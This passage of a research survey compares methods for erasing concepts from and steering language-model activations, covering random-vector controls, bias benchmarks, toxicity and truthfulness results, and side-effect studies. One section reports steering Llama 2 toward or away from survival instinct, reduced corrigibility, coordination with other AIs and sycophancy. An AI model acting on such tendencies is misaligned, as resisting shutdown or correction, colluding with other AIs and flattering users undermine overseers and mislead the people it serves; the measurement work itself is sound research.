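According to *LEACE*, *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows both theoretically and experimentally that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the vectors that are orthogonal to the concept. If so, a fall in accuracy after INLP can't be due entirely to the property under study. The selectivity control detects such damage only if the retrained output layer can't compensate for it.

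*LEACE* answers this criticism by repeating amnesic probing for part-of-speech tags with its own edit, which removes 17 dimensions instead of INLP's 360. The researchers edited one layer at a time and let the rest of the model run. The LEACE edit made little difference until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, whereas INLP did the most damage at layer 6. The paper infers that part-of-speech information affects BERT's predictions mainly at layer 11.

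The random edit in this comparison removed 18 dimensions, which is a fair match for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 360. Elazar and colleagues had compared INLP at each layer with the removal of equally many random directions. When BERT could see the word, they also found the largest effect of coarse tags at layer 11, a loss of 41 points. The peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect the disturbance from removing so many dimensions. This explanation is only plausible, because the two experiments used different tag sets, but it suggests that a matched control can correct for some of INLP's excess.

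Editing a single layer has another drawback, which is that later layers can rebuild the property. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Concept scrubbing, the procedure that *LEACE* introduces, therefore erases the concept at every layer:

1. Compute the LEACE edit for the activations entering the first layer, and apply it.
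2. Run the edited activations through that layer.
3. Compute a new edit for the activations that come out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Edits computed separately on the unedited model would not match these changed activations and might fail to erase the concept.

The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from the LLaMA and Pythia language models and measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's loss was 0.69 both before any edit and after they erased a random subspace of the same rank at every layer. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, the earlier method that also makes the class means equal. Erasing a subspace of that rank therefore doesn't by itself explain any of the increase from either method.

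The random baseline also can't explain why SAL did so much more damage than LEACE. Both methods remove all linearly available part-of-speech information and have the same random baseline, yet LEACE increases the loss by 1.04 bits and SAL by 2.55. The extra 1.51 bits must come from how SAL edits the vectors, since it does not adjust for correlations between features. The paper concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech. By the same reasoning, LEACE may overestimate it too, because a gentler edit might do less harm.

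*LEACE* also reports a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context. Its loss is 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than this baseline, with losses of 2.79, 3.57 and 3.20. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still have used token frequencies, so some of the damage presumably comes from giving each layer activations unlike any it was trained on. *LEACE* says that concept scrubbing still needs validation on much narrower concepts, with tests of whether behaviour changes as expected.

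### Matching an added vector

Size is easy to match when the edit adds a steering vector, because a random vector can be scaled to the same length. This control shows whether adding any vector of that length would have had the same effect.

A random vector is a weak control, though. The residual stream of GPT-2-XL has 1,600 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√1600, or 0.025. A random vector therefore has almost no component along most of the directions the model uses. A steering vector is computed from real activations and is likely to lie along directions in which activations normally vary, so it could have larger effects than a random vector regardless of the concept it represents.

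Two other controls address this. The first is a steering vector recomputed after shuffling the examples' labels, then rescaled to the original vector's length. The second is a real steering vector for an unrelated concept. For example, to test an anger vector, one would also measure how angry the output becomes with a weddings vector. Both controls come from the same model and procedure as the vector under test.

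Turner and colleagues compared activation addition with random vectors in an appendix. They drew the vectors' entries from a normal distribution and scaled the vectors to match the length of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each token position. At strength 1, the random vector had little visible effect on GPT-2-XL's text. At strength 10, which they used for steering, it noticeably shifted the output, but the text stayed about as coherent as before.

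They also measured how much each vector changed next-token probabilities on dozens of prompts. The anger vector changed them less than the random vector did, which they take as a sign that its effects are more targeted. That is possible, but the anger vector could also be weaker. Telling these explanations apart would require scoring the text generated with each vector for anger.

The appendix also describes a vector made by subtracting the activations for whitespace from those for a string of random characters. At a length comparable to the anger vector's, it disrupted the model's text, while the random-number vector did not. This supports the suspicion that vectors from real activations have stronger effects than random-number vectors, and that random-number vectors are the easier control to beat.

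Turner and colleagues also tested whether steering amounts to adding an extra word to the prompt. At layer 20, they added the difference between the starting embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" instead of the difference between the two words' activations at that layer. This had at most a very small effect on how angry the text was. But they note that vectors in the earliest layers are much shorter than those at layer 20, so the two edits differ in size as well as in content.

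The paper's main tables compare activation addition with the unedited model, prompting and other methods of controlling text, but not with random vectors. This omission matters most for small effects. With Llama 3, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108, and adding a random vector might also make text slightly less toxic. For a range of other topics, the paper measured how much more often the model discussed each topic with that topic's vector than without it. Scoring the same text for the rest of the topics would have provided the unrelated-concept control with almost no extra work.

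The other three founding papers also vary in what they compare. When Li and colleagues tried to raise truthfulness, a random direction made very little difference, while the difference in means worked much better. In Zou and colleagues' experiment on memorised quotations, a random vector hardly changed how often the model completed the quotations word for word, whereas steering against memorisation reduced this considerably. Panickssery and colleagues mainly compared adding a vector with subtracting it, and steering with prompting and finetuning. None of these comparisons used shuffled labels.

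Subtracting the same vector is a useful control. If steering only disturbed the model, adding and subtracting the vector would probably shift the outcome the same way. Opposite effects show that the direction matters, whatever it represents.

### Subtracting the effect of a random direction

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare their edit with both a random direction and the opposite sign. They asked language models to write long stories and had another model mark the main events. An event counted as "social" if it changed the relations between characters or the social structure around them. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be social, then added the probe's direction to the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct throughout a story.

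For each of 100 random seeds and six strengths, the model wrote four stories: one unsteered, one with the probe's direction added, one with it subtracted, and one with a random perpendicular vector of the same length added. The annotating model received the stories without condition labels. The outcome was the average share of a story's events that were social.

At strength 16, adding the direction raised this share by 17.13 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.36. But the random vector also lowered it, by 6.58 points (95% interval 1.92 to 11.16). If any push of this size costs about 6.58 points, the steering direction first had to make up that loss. Subtracting the control effect from the steering effect gives

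17.13 − (−6.58) = 23.71

Using unrounded numbers, the paper reports 23.70, with a 95% interval from 18.73 to 28.56. For the subtracted direction, the same calculation gives −24.36 − (−6.58) = −17.78. Subtracting the control makes the upward effect larger and the downward effect smaller, because social events would have fallen somewhat anyway.

Subtracting the random vector's effect can change whether a result is statistically significant, as well as its size. At strength 8, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 3.60 points compared with no steering, which was not significant. Compared with the random vector, the difference was 6.65 points, which was significant. A reader who saw only the second comparison might conclude that steering raised the share at that strength, when much of the difference came from the random vector lowering it.

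The calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that this random vector is typical. Jung and colleagues caution that one random direction is a limited control and can't show what arbitrary directions would do. Their interval reflects variation between the 100 seeds but not between random directions. Another random vector might have lowered the share by 1 point or raised it by 5.

Testing several random directions would give some idea of this spread. A steering direction that was no better than a random one would still have a 1 in 2 chance of having a larger effect than a single random direction. With 19 random directions, its chance of having the largest effect would be 1 in 20, the usual threshold for significance.

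The opposite sign provides a second estimate that doesn't depend on the random vector. Let s be the part of the effect that reverses when the vector is subtracted, and d the part that stays the same. At strength 16,

s + d = 17.13

−s + d = −24.36

so s is about 20.7 and d about −3.6. This calculation also suggests that disturbance makes social events less common, though by less than the random vector did. The estimate of 20.7 is close enough to 23.7 that the main finding doesn't depend on which control one prefers.

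A pilot study with another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, shows why both controls are useful. At strength 8, adding its probe's direction lowered the share of social events by 11.68 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.88. By the same calculation, s is only about 1 point and d about −13. Adding the direction also turned 22 of 30 stories into degenerate text, and subtracting it did so to 29 of 30, but none of the stories with a random vector degenerated. The random control therefore shows that the probe's direction had a special effect, which was to break the text, but only the comparison of signs shows that it gave no control over social events.

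Random edits are also a natural comparison when steering does not target a concept. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, steer several parallel answers to the same question away from each other so that they explore different ideas. At each token, their method adds a vector to each answer's activation. These vectors are perpendicular to each other and chosen to increase the volume that the resulting activations span.

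The main results compare this method with ordinary sampling at five temperatures. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote tests for computer programs at a temperature of 1, the tests covered 91.05% of the programs' lines with steering and 59.95% without it. The comparison doesn't show how much of this large improvement comes from optimising the vectors.

The method starts from random vectors that are perpendicular to all the activations, and these already increase the volume. For example, two answers whose activations are perpendicular and have lengths 10 and 1 span an area of 10. In the stronger of the two settings Zhu and colleagues tested, each added vector has a squared length of 50. Adding the random starting vectors increases the area to √(150 × 51), or about 87, while the best possible choice increases it to about 138. Running the model with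 the starting vectors alone would therefore be a well-matched control, with the same number of vectors, the same lengths and the same right angles between them.

### Looking for a selectivity control in steering

The selectivity control of amnesic probing gives back the information that was removed. It has no direct equivalent in steering, because adding a vector removes nothing. Researchers can still ask whether the named concept alone accounts for the change in output.

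Jung and colleagues found that when they added the social direction at strength 16, the share of events that changed a character's thoughts or feelings fell by 6.97 points, and the share that changed the physical world fell by 9.76 points. An event could belong to more than one category, so a rise in one did not force a fall in the others. The researchers conclude that steering changed the mix of events more broadly than intended.

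We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the vector is impure. Perhaps stories with more social events usually have fewer physical ones, in which case the side effects come from the concept itself. One could check this by prompting the model for more social events until their share rose as much as it did with the vector. If the other shares also fell by the same amount, the concept would be enough to explain the side effects. Restored accuracy supports a similar conclusion in amnesic probing.

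Turner and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, although their purpose was to show that steering differs from prompting. They measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. On sentences from documents about weddings, a weddings vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its original value, and putting the word "weddings" before each sentence had nearly the same effect, reducing it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the ratio was 0.994 with the vector and 1.132 with the word. Improving the model's predictions of text about weddings evidently does not have to worsen its predictions on other topics, as the prompt did.

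A more direct test would be to estimate the concept's direction from separate data, remove the component along it from the steering vector, and steer with what is left. If the output still changed as much, the vector would have been working through something else. But the result could be hard to interpret, because steering vectors can still work after large parts of them are removed. When Turner and colleagues added only the first 1,120 of the 1,600 coordinates of their weddings vector, the model wrote more wedding-related words on one prompt than with the whole vector.

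## Benchmarks of intended effects and side effects

Recovery tests and control edits help show how an edit changed a model's activations. Anyone who wants to use the edited model also needs to know whether it does its job better, and what it does worse. Debiasing researchers mostly tested this with a classifier that sorts people into professions. Steering researchers mostly score a model's text, which makes side effects harder to measure.

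### Professions and the TPR gap

The standard task uses short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019. Each is labeled with the person's gender and profession, and a classifier has to predict which of 28 professions the person has. A recruiting system might do something similar. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version with 393,423 biographies, a quarter of them for testing.

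For any profession, the true positive rate (TPR) for women is the share of women in that profession whom the classifier correctly places in it. The TPR gap is the difference between this rate and the one for men. If a classifier recognises 80% of male surgeons and 65% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.15. To get a single score, researchers take the root mean square over professions:

gap = √(average over professions of (TPR for men − TPR for women)²)

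Squaring prevents a gap that favours men in one profession from cancelling a gap that favours women in another. For example, gaps of 0.1 and −0.3 give a score of 0.22.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap correlates strongly with the share of women in a profession. Classifiers tend to miss women in professions with few women, so using one to find candidates could worsen an existing imbalance. The table therefore also includes this correlation.

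| Edit and input | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| INLP, summed word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 | 0.867 → 0.392 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 | – |

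With BERT, INLP roughly halves the gap and lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. LEACE reduces the gap slightly more and lowers accuracy by only 2 points. This fits the theory, since INLP trained 300 classifiers on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors and removed a direction for each, while LEACE needs to remove only one. The comparison is inexact because the two papers start from slightly different baselines.

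INLP also lowered the correlation more than deleting names and pronouns from the biographies did. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted those words, the correlation for a classifier based on word vectors was still 0.71. INLP reduced it to 0.425 with the words left in.

The gap between genders is meaningful only when reported with accuracy. A classifier that labels everyone a professor has a gap of zero, because it is right about every professor and wrong about everyone else, regardless of gender.

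### Refitting the classifier

The 77.3% for LEACE presumably comes from a profession classifier trained before the edit, since *LEACE* reports refitting as a separate step. Refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2 accuracy points lost but undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the dataset as a whole. Within a profession, the averages for men and women can still differ. The old classifier was not built to exploit those differences, but a new one can learn to if they help it predict professions.

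The size of the rebound seems to depend on the model or the setup. Singh and colleagues also retrained their classifier after applying LEACE, but they used GPT-2 activations, and the gap still fell by nearly half. INLP may also be less prone to this problem on the biographies, because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender classifier within a single profession, which is closer to what the TPR gap measures. Still, anyone who plans to retrain a classifier after an edit should measure the gap after retraining, because the figure of 0.084 would badly mislead them.

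### When the attribute predicts the task

The side effects of an edit also depend on how closely the attribute is tied to the task. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the strength of this link using tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, where dialect served as a proxy for race. The classifier had to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The researchers kept the tweets balanced overall by race and by sentiment, but changed how often each race was paired with each sentiment.

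When half the happy tweets were in African American English, INLP lowered the TPR gap between the two groups from 0.19 to 0.16 and lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, INLP lowered the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but also lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

This large drop in accuracy may overstate the damage done by the edit. If the test tweets had the same proportions, a classifier that ignored sentiment and guessed from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time. Some of the lost accuracy would then be what the edit was supposed to remove, and the rest would be damage. Testing on tweets in which race and sentiment were unrelated would help separate the two.

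The number of INLP rounds also gives some control over the trade-off. In the 80% condition, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. After that, both fell faster.

In the word-count version of the biographies task, the classifier has a separate weight for each word and profession, which makes side effects unusually easy to see. The words whose weights INLP changed most included *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her*, as intended, but also *specializes*, *english* and *practices*. On average, the weights of gender-biased words changed only 1.23 times as much as those of the vocabulary as a whole, so the edit was far from confined to gender.

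### Word similarity after debiasing

Word embeddings have many uses, so debiasing papers also checked whether an edited embedding still captured ordinary meaning. The usual test takes pairs of words that people have rated for similarity and computes the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines of the word vectors. Hard debiasing had barely changed such scores. INLP raised all four that Ravfogel and colleagues tried:

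| Test | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.489 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.728 |

It is surprising, as Ravfogel and colleagues note, that deleting information helps this much. They suggest, but do not test, that many words have a large gender component unrelated to how similar people think the words are. Another possibility is that the embedding has some dominant directions that distort cosines, and that removing them would help whether or not they relate to gender. Removing the same number of high-variance directions that do not predict gender would be a good way to tell these explanations apart. Until someone does this, the higher scores are evidence that INLP did no serious harm to ordinary words, but only weak evidence for anything more.

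Ravfogel and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of some words before and after removing gender information. The neighbours of ordinary words changed little: *lawyers* is still closest to *attorneys*, and *photographs* to *photograph*. First names changed much more. *Robert*'s nearest neighbour changed from *Richard* to *Pattinson*, and *Sophia*'s from *Anna* to *Hagia*. Without gender information, a first name's closest associations are often with famous people and places. That may be fine for a search engine, but it could cause errors in a system that needs to recognise names, and a similarity test on common nouns and verbs would not reveal the problem.

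There is also a small theorem about side effects. If one round of INLP removes the direction w, with length 1, then the distance between two words x and y changes by at most

|x·w − y·w|

Words with equal scores along w stay exactly the same distance apart. The bound applies to each round separately, so the changes can add up over 35 rounds, but it can still be used to identify the words at risk. No comparable bound applies after an edit in the middle of a transformer, because the later layers can magnify a small change.

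### Bias in the embedding and bias in the application

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) argues against measuring bias only in the vectors themselves, with WEAT or with projections onto a gender direction. Such intrinsic metrics depend only on the embedding, while application metrics, such as the TPR gap, measure the behavior of a system built on it. If the two do not correlate, a better intrinsic score is no reason to expect a fairer system.

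The LEACE results show why intrinsic measures can disagree with a classifier's TPR gap. The original and refitted classifiers received the same edited vectors, but one had a TPR gap of 0.084 and the other had a gap of 0.158. An intrinsic measure depends only on the vectors, so it would be the same for both classifiers and could not have predicted both gaps.

This weakens some of the evidence for INLP. The biographies are better evidence that the method can make a system fairer than the disappearance of WEAT associations from the embedding. Steering researchers avoid the worst of this problem because they usually measure a model's output. But they still face a milder version, since a model's choice between two printed answers may not predict what it writes when it isn't given options.

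### Toxicity and sentiment

Turner and colleagues tested activation addition on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. They took 1,000 prompts at a time and scored three properties of the continuations:

- Toxicity, as rated by Perspective API, an automatic classifier.
- Disfluency, which is the perplexity of the continuation according to a separate language model, so lower is better.
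- Relevance, which is the cosine similarity between a vector for the prompt and a vector for the continuation.

| Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered → steered | 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 | 0.369 → 0.329 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered → steered | 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 | 0.391 → 0.365 |

On OPT, toxicity fell by 16% while disfluency rose by 55%. On LLaMA-3, the newer model, both changes were small. Whether the drop in toxicity on OPT is worth the loss of fluency depends on the use, but a toxicity score alone doesn't measure that loss. Text that drifts off topic or becomes incoherent may also be less toxic because it has less content.

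Turner and colleagues report that prompting OPT to be less toxic gave a toxicity of 0.200 and a disfluency of 54.3, both much worse than doing nothing. But they took the baseline figures from an earlier paper, which sampled from the model's full range of possible next words, whereas their own experiments sampled only from the most likely ones. Restricting the choice tends to make text more fluent regardless of steering, so it would be unwise to conclude from these numbers that steering beats prompting.

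The sentiment results are stronger. The task was to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. For positive reviews, steering raised OPT's success rate from 17.5% to 43.2%, but also raised disfluency from 8.95 to 24.2. For negative reviews, success rose from 44.5% to 56.4%, which is much less impressive because the unsteered model already switched to a positive tone nearly half the time. PREADD-S, a competing method, had higher success rates with OPT in both directions, but its disfluency was about 68.

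To test whether steering damaged general knowledge, Turner and colleagues asked a steered model to complete factual sentences from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge. Its accuracy hardly changed. But they ran this test with the weddings vector, not the toxicity or sentiment vectors, whose side effects would matter to someone trying to make a model safer. They also say they did not examine effects on reasoning.

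### Truthfulness

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" every time, so the main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Two finetuned versions of GPT-3 judge the answers. In a human check, these judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

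The fairest comparison gives each method only 5% of the questions, about 40, to learn from. All the figures are for LLaMA-7B:

| Method | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Finetuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
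| Examples and intervention | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

The intervention worked, but putting examples in the prompt worked better. Combining the two helped a little more. The intervention made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions.

Dividing the first column by the second gives the informativeness score, which is about 89% for the intervention, 97% for the unedited model, and 100% with examples in the prompt. So part of the intervention's gain in truthfulness came with less informative answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and show that stronger interventions produce more refusals to comment.

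Gains were larger for models already finetuned to follow instructions. With directions computed from half the questions and tested on the other half, Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on the combined measure, and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. The method also increased the loss on ordinary web text, from 2.16 to 2.48 for LLaMA-7B and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna. If the loss is in natural-log units, as it usually is, Vicuna's perplexity roughly doubled. That is a large change for a method its inventors call minimally invasive, although perplexity on web text may not matter much to someone who only wants questions answered.

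The same edit evidently did not destroy LLaMA-7B's knowledge, as its accuracy also rose on other benchmarks. Without further tuning, accuracy increased from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. On the first two, the model only had to rank the true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Li and colleagues describe the improvement on MMLU as stronger than the others and suggest that its questions resemble TruthfulQA's, but accuracy on Natural Questions rose by slightly more percentage points.

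### Seven behaviours of Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues measured more behaviours, including some that matter for AI safety, such as corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model), survival instinct (a preference for avoiding shutdown) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). For each behaviour, they used 50 held-out multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. They also removed the answer options and had GPT-4 rate the model's free-form replies. The stated scale was 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1, so GPT-4 must have given some zeros.

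The table shows six of the seven behaviours. Each cell gives the scores with the vector subtracted, with no steering and with the vector added.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 13B model | Open-ended, 7B model | MMLU, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45, 0.57, 0.83 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 | 0.59, 0.63, 0.64 |
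| Hallucination | 0.42, 0.54, 0.78 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 | 0.57, 0.63, 0.64 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44, 0.49, 0.66 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28, 0.35, 0.63 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 | 0.59, 0.63, 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 | 0.58, 0.63, 0.64 |

In the first two columns, the scores in most rows rise from left to right, as they should. Panickssery and colleagues say this happened for every behaviour, but in the table, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score, and subtracting the coordination vector raised the open-ended one. Adding the sycophancy vector did raise the open-ended score. The two formats used models of different sizes, so this is not a clean comparison, but the different results for sycophancy are a good reason to test both.

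The paper describes the effect on MMLU as insignificant, and most of the changes are small. But this version of MMLU had only two answer options, so guessing would score 0.5. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.57, nearly half of the distance to chance. Subtracting the sycophancy vector caused the next largest drop. A safety researcher would want to subtract both of these vectors. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 570 questions, but it is worrying that subtracting any of the six vectors lowered the score.

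Adding the vector gave a higher multiple-choice score than a system prompt for the behaviour in four of the seven cases and a lower one in the other three. Using both gave a higher score than either alone in five cases. In open-ended replies, finetuning on the same data had a stronger effect than steering for five of the seven behaviours, but it failed for sycophancy, scoring zero. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise the finetuning and that better prompts might exist.

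### Stricter comparisons with prompting

By 2024 it was fairly clear that these evaluations were too lenient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) called for tests in contexts that resemble actual use, measures that account for the probabilities a model assigns to text, scores that can be compared across behaviours, and proper baselines. The paper's own evaluation along these lines found some interventions less effective than earlier papers had reported.

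*AxBench* (2025) put steering, prompting and finetuning through the same test on a large scale, with 500 concepts. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. So a method can't score well by filling its output with the concept until the text stops making sense. Prompting scored highest, followed by finetuning and then the steering methods available at the time.

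AxBench's only measures of side effects were relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) extends the test to 15 measures in a suite called SteerScope. It also tests each steered model's language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, exact instruction following, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. The paper compares 23 methods, including prompting and two forms of finetuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. As a control, it also includes a vector computed from shuffled labels.

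SteerScope also handles steering strength better. Every steering method has a strength setting, and a comparison at one setting can make almost any method look good or bad. Yang and colleagues therefore run each method at a range of strengths and plot how well it expresses the concept against the combined side effects. One method is better than another if it expresses the concept better at the same level of side effects.

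By this standard, no activation steering method beat a well-written prompt on either model. Some made the model express the concept more strongly, but always with more side effects. On the larger model, A-PSR, which adjusts its strength at each token, raised concept expression by 1.30 on the scale from 0 to 2 but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 after normalisation. Across methods, stronger effects generally came with worse side effects. Methods that learn their vectors by training did better than those that simply subtract averages, which the founding papers mostly used.

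Yang and colleagues also tested the vectors, which they had computed from English data, on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors often induced the concept about as well as in English, but they reduced relevance and fluency more, which measuring only the intended effect would have missed.

This evidence against steering has limits. The concepts come from a public list of features found inside Gemma, and it is easy to ask a model to express a named concept. Steering might compare better with prompting on traits that are hard to describe or that a model conceals. The two models are also small by current standards. The combined side-effect score depends on how one weighs harms such as worse mathematics and more social bias, so a developer with a particular worry should look at the separate measures. Still, this is the broadest test so far, and researchers now have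 little excuse for leaving out a good prompt as a baseline.

### Side effects on other behaviours

General benchmarks can miss many changes that users would notice. A model may become curt or pushy while its MMLU score stays the same. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring the model on 67 behaviours, from concision to disclosure of uncertainty.

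For each behaviour they computed a difference in means and checked that it really changed the behaviour it was meant to change. Only 47 to 52 of the 67 passed, depending on the model. Then, for each one that passed:

1. They found the widest range of strengths at which the model's text did not break down.
2. They generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within this range.
3. A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
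4. For each behaviour, they fitted a line to the ratings as strength increased, and multiplied its slope by the width of the range to get the total change.

Across the three models, 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. Steering along random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain these effects.

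The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, measured across the whole usable range of strengths, so many of these side effects would be hard to notice in a single conversation. But the top tenth of significant changes exceeded 0.76 points in the two larger models, and some in the smallest model exceeded one point.

The side effects were also less varied than the raw count suggests. One pattern, the model becoming more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variation. For example, steering toward initiative also makes explanations longer and concise answers rarer, but reply length explains at most 19% of the effects overall.

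The similarity between two steering vectors predicted their side effects poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best alternative measure explained 23%. No symmetric measure can predict side effects perfectly, because the effect of steering toward A on B can differ from the effect of steering toward B on A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

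Ong and colleagues did better by using ordinary text to estimate how steering at one layer would affect later layers, then applying a probe for each behaviour there. For the large side effects they flagged, this method predicted the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, examines another way to reduce the side effects of steering. The paper extracts vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Steering against a trait during generation reduced it but could also lower MMLU scores. Adding the vector for the unwanted trait during finetuning, so that the training data shifted the model less in that direction, limited the trait with less harm to the model's abilities. After training, the model runs without the vector.

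### Steering applied to gender bias

The two literatures can most easily share a benchmark on gender bias, but the biographies task does not suit ordinary steering. Refitting the profession classifier cancels the effect of a fixed vector, as it does with a probe, so the TPR gap stays the same. Without refitting, the gap may shrink only because the vector raises everybody's score for a profession such as surgeon. The classifier then recognises more surgeons of both genders, and the gap narrows as both rates approach 100%, but the classifier also mistakes more people in other professions for surgeons.

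Singh and colleagues avoided this by shifting only one gender. Their paper is the clearest example of steering research that kept the entire old benchmark, with the biographies, the accuracy, the TPR gap and a retrained classifier.

Work on steering chat models instead tests whether their answers differ between groups. *FairSteer* (2025), for example, trains a linear classifier to detect activations associated with biased answers and adds a debiasing vector only when the classifier detects them. Its tests include question answering, open-ended text and counterfactual inputs, which change only the social group mentioned. These tests still compare groups, as the debiasing literature does, but a gap in recognition rates has no obvious meaning when a model is writing a paragraph.

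Yang and colleagues measure social bias as a side effect for each of their 500 concepts, using BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer and the model should say so. The other questions test whether a stereotype overrides the answer given in the text. SteerScope ignores the sign of the bias score and compares only its size before and after steering. A vector that turned a small bias in favour of a stereotype into an equally small bias against it would therefore count as having no effect. That is reasonable for a summary, but someone steering against gender bias would want to see the sign, because increasing the steering strength can easily overshoot.

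From the older measures, steering research has mostly kept the practice of reporting a main-task score alongside the score for the intended effect. Tests such as MMLU have replaced profession accuracy as the main-task score, and fluency ratings serve roughly the same purpose as word similarity did for embeddings. The TPR gap is still used mainly where a classifier takes the activations as input.

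## Replications and literature surveys

Most early results for debiasing and steering came from the people who invented the methods. They chose the models, the datasets and often the settings, which can make a method look better than it does elsewhere. Other researchers have since repeated many of the experiments with more models, attributes or prompts, and the results have usually been less impressive.

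### One projection or thirty-five

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the INLP paper's gender experiments on GloVe word embeddings and got nearly the same results. They then ran the experiments with mean projection. In one test, a linear classifier had to sort words into male, female and neutral, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Mean projection, which needs two directions for three classes, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 34.18%. INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%. With only male and female words, a single mean projection lowered accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to match it.

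The extra rounds of INLP didn't hide gender from a nonlinear classifier either. A small neural network recovered it with 81.6% accuracy after one mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds.

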